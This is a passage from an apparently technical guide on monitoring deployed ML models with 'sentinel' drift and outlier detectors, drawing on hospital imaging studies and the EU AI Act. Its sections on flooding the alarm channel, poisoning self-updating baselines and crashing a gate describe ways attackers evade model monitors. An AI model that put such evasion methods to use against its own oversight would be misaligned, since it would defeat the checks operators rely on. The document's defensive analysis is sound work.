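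The researchers recommend a stricter rule. When the commercial model finds no bleeding, for example, the sentinel should display a warning to trust that result less only if all five networks disagree with it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common bleeding is. If 30% of patients have it, correcting the flagged errors would raise accuracy on these negative results by 3.4%, with false alarms on 1.1% of them. If 5% have it, the gain is 0.4% and the false alarm rate is 1.4%.

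### Two studies of the pandemic

COVID-19 caused a real data shift with a known date. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group near Toronto took between 2016 and 2020. The primary model detected 14 conditions. One drift detector monitored an autoencoder's features, one monitored the primary model's 14 output probabilities, and one combined the two. All three used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the two-sample test described earlier.

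Kore and colleagues replayed the pandemic by repeatedly comparing 500 X-rays from a 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the two periods. The combined detector raised an alarm as COVID-19 arrived, but with a delay. Some delay was inevitable, because a 30-day period that begins before an outbreak contains many normal images. The researchers did not correct for the extra false alarms that repeated tests cause.

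The model's average AUROC hardly changed during the first wave. Kore and colleagues conclude that measured performance is a poor proxy for drift. This drift alarm was also poor evidence of harm, since the model seemed to do its 14 tasks about as well as before.

Measured performance can also be misleading. The correct answers in this study came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and a new disease might change how accurately the software reads them. Averages can hide problems too. When the researchers simulated a rise in patients from one hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, but scores for some individual conditions changed more.

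A hospital that tests its model on a fixed mix of patients can miss a real decline in accuracy. Suppose the model is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month to match its patients. It measures an error rate of 9.2%. If the hospital's patients later become 10% men and 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%. A drift alarm would prompt the hospital to update its sample, which is one of the uses Kore and colleagues propose.

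Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied the same pandemic using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals from 2010 to August 2020. The primary model used laboratory results, blood transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The detector applied MMD to the model's predictions.

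Their test found no shift when they analyzed the pandemic as one long period. When they used a moving 14-day window, it found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

The detector also found shifts in several other comparisons:

- between older and younger patients
- for patients who arrived from nursing homes or other acute care hospitals
- when a model trained at community hospitals moved to academic ones, though not in the other direction
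- when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP (used to diagnose heart failure) and D-dimer (used to look for blood clots).

The changes in blood tests did real harm. For patients with respiratory disease, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12.

The detector found no shift between men and women, for whom the model worked about equally well. It also found none when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. The detector monitored only the model's predictions, so the troponin result does not show that they stayed as accurate after the switch.

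### How many cases a detector needs

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) simulated shifts in a collection of 130,486 retinal images. The primary model screened the images for eye damage caused by diabetes. Their best detector was a domain classifier, trained to tell old images from new ones. The table gives the number of new images used for both training and testing. It also includes simulated shifts from Kore and colleagues, who replaced part of a batch with data from patients in one group.

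| Simulated shift | New images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, quality worse than in any reference image | 150 | Always detected |
| Retina, more images of lower quality | 1,000 | Always detected |
| Retina, more patients with other conditions | 1,000 | Always detected |
| Retina, different mix of men and women | 30,500 | Detected 79% of the time |
| Chest, 5% replaced with patients aged 18–35 | 4,000 | Detected |
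| Chest, 30% replaced with patients over 65 | 4,000 | Detected, but smaller changes were not |
| Chest, 40% replaced with men | 4,000 | Detected |
| Chest, up to 50% replaced with men | 500 | Not detected |

The number of cases therefore depends heavily on the type of shift. Kore and colleagues could not explain why young patients were so much easier to detect than old ones, and worried that such differences could leave some groups less protected. Part of the reason may be that young patients were only 6% of the total, so replacing 5% of the batch with them nearly doubled their share, to about 11%. Patients over 65 were already 62%, and replacing 30% of the batch raised their share only to 73%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the detectors were better at finding extra inpatients than extra outpatients, even though inpatients were more common.

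Failing to detect a change in the mix of men and women may not matter much, because the retina model detected the disease in 66% of affected patients of either sex. Its detection rate varied more by ethnicity, from 50% to 79%. A builder can use differences like these to decide which shifts the sentinel must detect, and then work out how long the site would take to collect enough cases. Collecting 4,000 chest X-rays would take less than half a day at the imagined hospital but more than a year at the small clinic.

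### What simulated shifts can show

In a simulation, the builder knows exactly what changed and when, and can strengthen the change in steps to find the weakest one that the sentinel detects. The builder can also measure the harm directly by running the primary model on the same images before and after the change. Badea and colleagues used this comparison to separate detectable changes from harmful ones.

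Real shifts seldom change one thing at a time. During COVID-19, hospitals saw X-rays with an unusual pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs, while many patients with other illnesses stayed away. Blurring an old X-ray to simulate a shift does not reproduce either change. Even selecting real patients, as Kore and colleagues did, can leave out what causes a shift in practice, such as a new clinic that serves younger people and uses a different scanner.

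A detection rate on simulated shifts is also an average over the shifts the builder chose to simulate. If half of them are severe blur, the sentinel may look excellent even though severe blur may never happen. Simulation also can't show how often each shift will occur, so it can't predict what share of alarms will be real. Replaying a known past change, such as a scanner replacement, is a useful intermediate test because the data and its timing are real.

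### Silent running

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines silent deployment as running a tool on live cases while logging its outputs, hiding them from decision-makers and comparing them with what happens. Hiding the outputs prevents them from affecting treatment, and therefore the outcomes used to judge them. For example, *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted the length of 1,052 hospital stays over six months while clinicians saw none of its predictions.

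Hospitals have mostly used silent running to test primary models, but the results are relevant to sentinels too. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography model on 9,266 live cases at 12 London sites. They had set its threshold using data from 2016, but the trial took place in 2023. After about two weeks, they found that the model would have called back 11.3% of women for further tests at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers.

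The model still distinguished cancers from healthy breasts as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both old and new cases, and only the threshold was wrong. A sentinel's threshold can fail in the same way, and an AUROC measured before deployment would not reveal the failure.

The older data contained a clue. The model called back 10.9% of women scanned on one manufacturer's newer machines, compared with 6.3% on that manufacturer's older ones. Only 4,692 cases came from the newer machines and 77,840 from the older ones, so the higher rate barely affected the average. A test that held out a whole scanner model would have made the difference obvious.

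Performance can also be worse than expected. In *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) ran a model live at 12 US hospitals to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, for research only. Its AUROC was above 0.95 on public datasets, 0.80 on the hospitals' own earlier images and 0.70 in live use. An outlier detector screened the images first and rejected about 10% of them. The researchers confirmed by eye that these were outliers, but at the same rate the imagined hospital would have 1,000 images rejected a day.

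Sun and colleagues found no significant drift over 19 weeks, but this is fairly weak evidence of stability because the later weeks included only 258 patients with COVID-19. When they divided those weeks into four periods, the AUROC varied between 0.66 and 0.74, and each figure was uncertain by at least 0.06 in either direction. Kelly and colleagues also report that large weekly variation made drift hard to detect.

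A silent run is good for measuring false alarms but poor for measuring misses. Suppose the imagined hospital's sentinel flags 109 images a day, of which 9 are unsuitable, and misses one other unsuitable image. Staff can review every flagged image and calculate the precision within a few weeks. But the missed image is among 9,891 accepted images, so a random check of 1,000 of them would probably find nothing. The hospital can better estimate the miss rate by adding known bad images, such as old knee X-rays, to the sentinel's input during the silent run and counting how many it flags.

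Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform at two British hospital trusts by running past X-rays through it. At one site, it flagged 78 of 898 images as outliers. But they had calculated the threshold from those same images in a way that would flag slightly under 10% of them whatever they looked like, so the result doesn't measure the false positive rate.

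The paper reports that about 90% of the 78 flagged images had a real quality problem, but its breakdown covers only 66 of them, or 85%. The problems included 16 cases of implants or other medical devices, which are common in hospital X-rays and may not affect the primary model.

The platform took 20 seconds to process an image and show the results on its dashboard, but this doesn't measure how quickly it detects a drift. The platform also used CUSUM charts to track how often two commercial products reported each finding, and four findings triggered an alarm. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers ran many charts without correcting for the number of charts, so some of the alarms may have been due to chance.

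The researchers could not check the second site's image and prediction data, because the platform deleted it after 30 days, before they had extracted it. A silent run therefore needs a plan for keeping its records. *The silent trial* adds that a run needs enough patients to produce results in a reasonable time, and a clinician who can secure funding and argue for the tool's use.

### Whether alarms led to useful corrections

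The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models in routine practice. Neither Kore and colleagues nor Luis and colleagues tested a correction.

Subasri and colleagues ran a simulation that replayed hospital records from March 2019 to August 2020. When the drift detector raised an alarm, they retrained the mortality model on recent patients. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model alone. The best version used the previous 60 days of data and tested 1,000 hospital stays for drift. Training for too long erased what the model had learned earlier.

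The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper reports that retraining raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with the unchanged model. Since an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, close to chance. Yet the paper also reports scores of 0.75 to 0.87 for the original model on the main groups of diagnoses, so 0.44 is probably an error. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings using the same 18 months of data they used to measure the improvement, which would inflate any figure.

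The mammography trial is the clearest case of a correction during live use, although people reviewing the call-back rate raised the warning, not an automatic alarm. Kelly and colleagues used the new data to raise the threshold. The model's call-back rate then fell from 11.3% to 6.7% at one service and from 12.3% to 10% at the other, still well above the human readers' rate of 4.7% at both. Screening found only 73 cancers in the whole trial, too few to tell whether the stricter threshold made the model miss more of them.

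## Connecting the sentinel, responding to alarms and keeping it current

Once a sentinel has passed its tests, the operator must decide where to connect it. Its position determines how long users wait for the primary model's answer and whether an alarm arrives before anyone acts on that answer.

### Before, beside or after the primary model

Suppose the imagined hospital's sentinel takes 0.1 seconds to check an X-ray and the classifier takes 0.3 seconds to read one. The sentinel can act as a gate, checking each image first and passing only those it accepts to the classifier. It can instead run at the same time as the classifier, with a controller holding the classifier's answer until both have finished. Or it can run afterwards, checking logged copies of images the classifier has already read.

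| | Gate | Beside, answer held | Afterwards, on logged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to an answer | 0.4 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| What an alarm can prevent | The classifier reading the image, and anyone using the answer | Anyone using the answer | Further use of an answer already released, and later errors |
| If the sentinel crashes | Images stop, or pass unchecked | Answers stop, or go out unchecked | Answers continue, but alarms stop |

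If the sentinel runs beside the classifier but nothing holds the answer, an alarm may come too late, as it does with logged images.

A sentinel that uses the primary model's features can't be a gate, because the model has to process the input first. NVIDIA's *Guardrails* describes both kinds of check for models that simulate physics, such as the airflow around a car. The gate takes 22 measurements of a 3D shape and labels it OK, WARN or REJECT. The internal check compares the model's features with those from training, but it only issues a warning and lets the prediction continue. NVIDIA suggests using both, because the gate catches gross errors, such as the wrong class of vehicle, and the internal check catches subtler ones.

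The operator has to decide in advance what a gate or controller should do if the sentinel crashes. The hospital receives about 417 images an hour, and an unsuitable one arrives every two to three hours. If the sentinel is down for an hour and images pass unchecked, the classifier will probably read one unsuitable image at most. If the images are held back instead, about 417 of them go without the classifier's answer. Letting images through may therefore do less harm. But where people attack the system, as they do with chatbots, anyone who can crash the sentinel could then get inputs to the model unchecked.

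A sentinel crash is easiest to overlook when the sentinel works on logged inputs, because a day without alarms could also mean that the inputs were normal. The hospital could send the sentinel an old knee X-ray every hour and alert an engineer if no alarm follows within a few minutes.

### Seldon's asynchronous design

Seldon's *Deployment*, a guide to running Alibi Detect, shows how to check copies of inputs without slowing the primary model. The example uses a CIFAR-10 classifier:

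1. A user sends an image, and the classifier returns its prediction.
2. A logger sends a copy of the request to an event broker, a program that distributes messages to other programs.
3. The broker passes the copy to separate detectors for outliers, drift or adversarial inputs.
4. Each detector's result becomes a new message, which other components can store or turn into an alert.

In the demonstration, Seldon adds random noise to an image. The outlier detector flags it, but the classifier still labels it correctly. The design can't block an answer, which did no harm here because the prediction was correct, and a gate would have withheld it. An unblocked answer could do harm if the input were a knee X-ray.

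The drift detector collects 5,000 requests, tests them together, then clears the batch and starts again. At the imagined hospital the test would run twice a day, but at the clinic that takes 50 X-rays a week it would run about once every two years. If a scanner fails when the batch is half full, half of the images in the next test will be normal, so a mild fault might not trigger an alarm until the test after that.

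If a detector crashes in a design like this, the classifier keeps making predictions. The detector can catch up later only if the broker has stored the messages it missed.

Alibi Detect's adversarial detector can also try to repair an input, but the system would have to hold its answer until the detector finished. An autoencoder rebuilds each image, and the detector measures how much the classifier's probabilities change. If they change a lot, the system uses the classifier's prediction for the rebuilt image. This raised accuracy on attacked images from almost 0% to over 80%. However, the attacks were stored examples made to fool the classifier, so the result doesn't show how well the repair would work against an attack designed to evade the detector too.

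### The present, the near past and the near future

In *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) propose running three monitors together. The present-time monitor checks whether the current value is within its limits. The near-past monitor looks for patterns over a recent window, such as an output that has started to swing back and forth. The near-future monitor follows the trend and raises an alarm if the output is about to leave its limits. A controller combines the primary model's output with the monitors' results to produce the "safe output". A separate system analyses stored data to detect drift and adjust the live monitors.

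They argue that a well-designed industrial system can survive one wrong prediction because its engineers have removed single points of failure. Repeated wrong predictions are more dangerous because another part of the system may fail in the meantime.

Only the present-time monitor had results when the paper was written. It guarded a Renault machine-learning model that inspects photographs of welds, and it flagged images that were too dark, too bright or too blurred. An independent laboratory tested the monitor on 11,000 images. Depending on the fault, the monitor detected 90% to 100% of the images with medium or strong alterations, with a precision of 68% to 79%. The laboratory counted altered images, not wrong predictions, so the test does not measure how many of the model's mistakes the monitor would stop.

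Following a trend works best when values change smoothly. In the hospital's slow fault, the daily count of flagged images rises by 2 a day, with a standard deviation of 10. The slope of a trend line fitted to seven days of counts has a standard error of about 1.9 a day, so seven days are too few to reliably distinguish this rise from no rise. After 14 days the standard error is about 0.7 and the rise is clear, but by then the hospital's CUSUM would usually have raised an alarm.

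### Choosing a response

A single-input alarm usually needs an automatic response, because someone is waiting for the model's answer. A stream alarm concerns many inputs and could have many causes, so a person normally has to investigate before making any permanent change.

| Response | Alarm about one X-ray | Alarm about the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Withhold the answer and ask for a new image | Suspend the classifier |
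| Use a simpler fallback | Put the image in the ordinary reading queue | Put all images from the affected scanner in that queue |
| Send to a person | A radiographer looks at the image | An engineer looks for the cause, and a radiologist labels a sample |
| Log | Record a mild alarm for later review | Record a change that staff already know is harmless |
| Retrain | Not because of one image | After someone has found the cause and collected correct labels |

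The fallback must not have the same weakness as the primary model. For example, if the sentinel flags a knee X-ray sent to a chest X-ray classifier, switching to an older chest classifier would not help, but sending the image to the ordinary reading queue would.

Retraining suits a lasting change, such as a new scanner. If a scanner is faulty, the hospital should repair it, because a model retrained on the faulty images could do worse after the repair.

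The operator can also set two thresholds. By default, NVIDIA's gate gives a warning when a shape scores above the 99th percentile of the training scores and rejects it above the 99.9th. If the hospital's sentinel did the same, it would reject about 10 normal images a day and attach a warning to about 90 more. Staff would only have to check the rejected images, but some unsuitable images would get just a warning.

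Staff need to know the probable cause of a stream alarm to choose a response. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, warns that they may struggle to tell a broken data pipeline from outdated inputs, a worse model or a real change in the population. A useful alarm at the hospital would therefore name the scanner involved, give the date the change began and include some of the most unusual images.

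There is little evidence on which responses work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software largely automates detection and notification, while people still do much of the investigation and response. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or tool, only nine evaluated it in live production, and 45 gave no formal evaluation.

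### The cost of checking alarms

At a false positive rate of 1%, the hospital's sentinel raises 109 alarms a day. If each takes three minutes to check, staff spend about five and a half hours a day on them. Nine of the alarms are real, so staff spend about 36 minutes for each unsuitable image they find. Over a year, that is almost 2,000 hours of checking, more than one full-time job.

The hospital could reduce the work by raising the threshold. With a false positive rate of 0.3%, it would get about 39 alarms and two hours of work a day, if the sentinel still caught nine unsuitable images. It could also make each check faster by showing the image on screen with the alarm. If a radiographer then needed only 20 seconds to judge each image, 109 alarms would take 36 minutes.

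### When staff stop reading alarms

People who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study, engineers discussed false alarms more than any other problem. Some teams silenced alerts, so they could miss real drops in performance. One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a survey of 91 practitioners, also reports alert fatigue, along with difficulty setting thresholds. The practitioners wanted tools that recommend fixes as well as report problems.

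A poor choice of drift detector can cause this fatigue within days. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 columns and no drift. One of the detectors was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It sorts a column's values into bins, usually ten, and compares the share of recent inputs in each bin, pᵢ, with the share of reference inputs, qᵢ:

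PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Singh used the standard industry threshold of 0.2. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm.

| Inputs a day | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 of 30 | 0.4 of 30 |
| 100 | 29 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The PSI fails on small batches because of random variation. With ten bins and n recent inputs, its average value without drift is roughly 9/n. With 50 inputs this is 0.18, just below the threshold, and checking 14 columns creates 14 chances to exceed the threshold. With 200 inputs the average is only 0.045.

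Singh also concludes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduces the other detectors' false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. The software may have applied the correction in both cases.

Computer security teams can reduce the number of alerts without discarding the evidence. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a system that adds up the risk from each user or machine and alerts staff only when the total passes a threshold.

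Suppose the hospital has 20 scanners that each average five false alarms a day, and it alerts an engineer only if one scanner reaches 15 alarms in a day. If false alarms are independent, they will trigger an alert by chance about twice a year. A faulty scanner would soon reach the limit, but the hospital would still need to screen individual images because a single knee X-ray wouldn't trigger an alert. It could do this automatically by sending every flagged image to the ordinary queue.

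### Flooding the alarm channel

An attacker can also create alarm fatigue on purpose. Suppose the sentinel guards an online service whose staff can review 120 alarms a day, and an attacker sends 1,000 strange but harmless inputs along with one harmful one. The staff now have more than 1,100 alarms. If they review 120 at random, they have about an 11% chance of seeing the harmful one.

If the service withholds every flagged answer until someone has reviewed it, the attacker gains nothing from the harmful input, but honest users whose inputs were flagged by mistake wait much longer. If the service releases unreviewed answers when the queue is full, the attacker can get the harmful answer by flooding the queue.

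Grouping alarms by account would turn a flood of alarms from one account into a single case. The operator should then block or slow that account rather than just silence its alarms, because the harmful input may be among those that raised them. An attacker with many accounts could get around this, so the operator may also need to limit how many inputs new accounts can send.

### Shared blind spots

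One of Kaakai and Raffi's design principles is that a monitor should not fail in the same way and at the same time as the model it guards. A sentinel that uses the primary model's features can break this rule. For example, it would often pass a dog that Li and colleagues' three-category classifier had labelled a cat.

The overlap between the classifier's errors and the sentinel's misses can matter more than either model's separate error rate. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 20% of unfamiliar images and the sentinel misses 20% of them. Both models fail on 4% of the images if their failures are independent, but on 20% if they always fail on the same images. An operator can measure the overlap only by testing the two models together.

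The two models can also share a fault outside their networks. If the software that prepares images cuts off the edges, and the hospital used the same software to prepare the reference data, the sentinel will treat the damaged images as normal. A simple check of the original file, such as measuring its size and brightness, would not depend on that software.

But a completely separate sentinel isn't always better. In Dario and colleagues' tests on ordinary images, the monitor that used the primary model's activations raised far fewer false alarms than the one that checked only the input.

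### Baselines that learn the wrong lesson

A sentinel that updates its own reference data can come to treat a fault as normal, as the seven-day baseline did with the worn-out scanner. An attacker can exploit this by planting data that is unusual, but not enough to trigger an alarm.

Suppose a sentinel tracks one number whose normal mean is 0 and raises an alarm at 3 above the current mean, m. Each night it resets m to the average of the inputs it accepted that day. An attacker who supplies a share f of these inputs keeps them just below the limit. If everyone else's inputs still average 0, the new mean is:

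new m = f × (m + 3)

If the attacker supplies 5% of the inputs, m settles at about 0.16, so the attack barely moves the limit. If the attacker supplies half, m approaches 3 and the limit approaches 6. If the sentinel keeps a separate baseline for each user, the attacker supplies all the data for one baseline, and its limit rises by 3 every night without end.

This example assumes that the sentinel doesn't also update its estimate of how much normal inputs vary. If it does, a few planted inputs can do far more damage. Adding 20 conversations stopped most of the false alarms that Feng and colleagues' detector raised on Swahili, so an attacker who planted 20 harmful conversations of an unfamiliar kind could presumably make later ones of that kind look normal.

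The safest rule is to add no input to the reference data until someone has checked it. Checking everything is impractical at 10,000 images a day, but the hospital can check a random sample, limit how many images come from any one source, and compare each new baseline with the original before using it.

### A maintenance routine

A sentinel needs maintenance whenever its primary model changes, and also when normal inputs change. A reasonable routine has five parts:

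1. **Keep a frozen reference set.** Store the original reference data where the live system cannot alter it. Use a separate working copy for updates, and compare recent inputs with both.
2. **Version the two models together.** Each release should record the primary model, the sentinel, the threshold and the software that prepares the inputs. If the operator returns to an older primary model, the matching sentinel should return with it.
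3. **Recalibrate after each retraining.** Retraining changes the primary model's features, so a distance of 50 may be ordinary in the new version even if it was extreme in the old one. Refit any sentinel that uses those features, then set the threshold on clean, recent inputs that neither model trained on.
4. **Add verified harmless anomalies.** When staff confirm that a new scanner's images are good and that the classifier handles them well, add some to the working reference data. Then check that the sentinel still catches bad images from that scanner.
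5. **Re-run known shifts.** Keep examples of past faults, such as knee X-rays and blurred images, and test every new release on them before using it.

NVIDIA's internal check makes versioning easier because it stores its calibration in the same file as the model. But if someone loads a file saved without the check into a model that has it, the check has no calibration until the next training run. A test on known faults would reveal the missing calibration before release.

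The stored test set must contain enough faults to reveal a decline. If a sentinel normally catches 90% of 50 stored faults, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a fall to 85% could easily be due to chance. With 500 faults, the standard error is 1.3 points and the fall would be clear. If builders keep adjusting the sentinel until it passes the same tests, they will eventually overfit it to them, so the operator should add examples from each new incident and keep some examples hidden from the builders.

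### What the EU AI Act requires

A sentinel could help meet some of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, although the Act doesn't require one by name. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* gives the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. If the system keeps learning in use, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Where appropriate, the system must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to planted training data and adversarial inputs.

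The provider, usually the company that developed the system, is partly responsible for monitoring it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and have a written monitoring plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for that plan.

An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, is called a deployer and has its own duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities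 without undue delay. A sentinel's alarm could be such a reason, so a hospital should decide in advance who can suspend the classifier.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment published by the Council of the EU (2026) postponed the rules in Articles 15 and 26:

- until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding whether a person is creditworthy
- until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

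Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Article 72 is outside the postponed sections, so it formally took effect on the Act's general date, 2 August 2026. It probably has little practical effect so far, because the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements that the provider must monitor are postponed.

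It is also unclear how much robustness will be enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Article 15. Official technical standards should eventually help, because the law presumes that a system that meets them complies with the matching requirements. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on how providers manage quality. The others are still in development.
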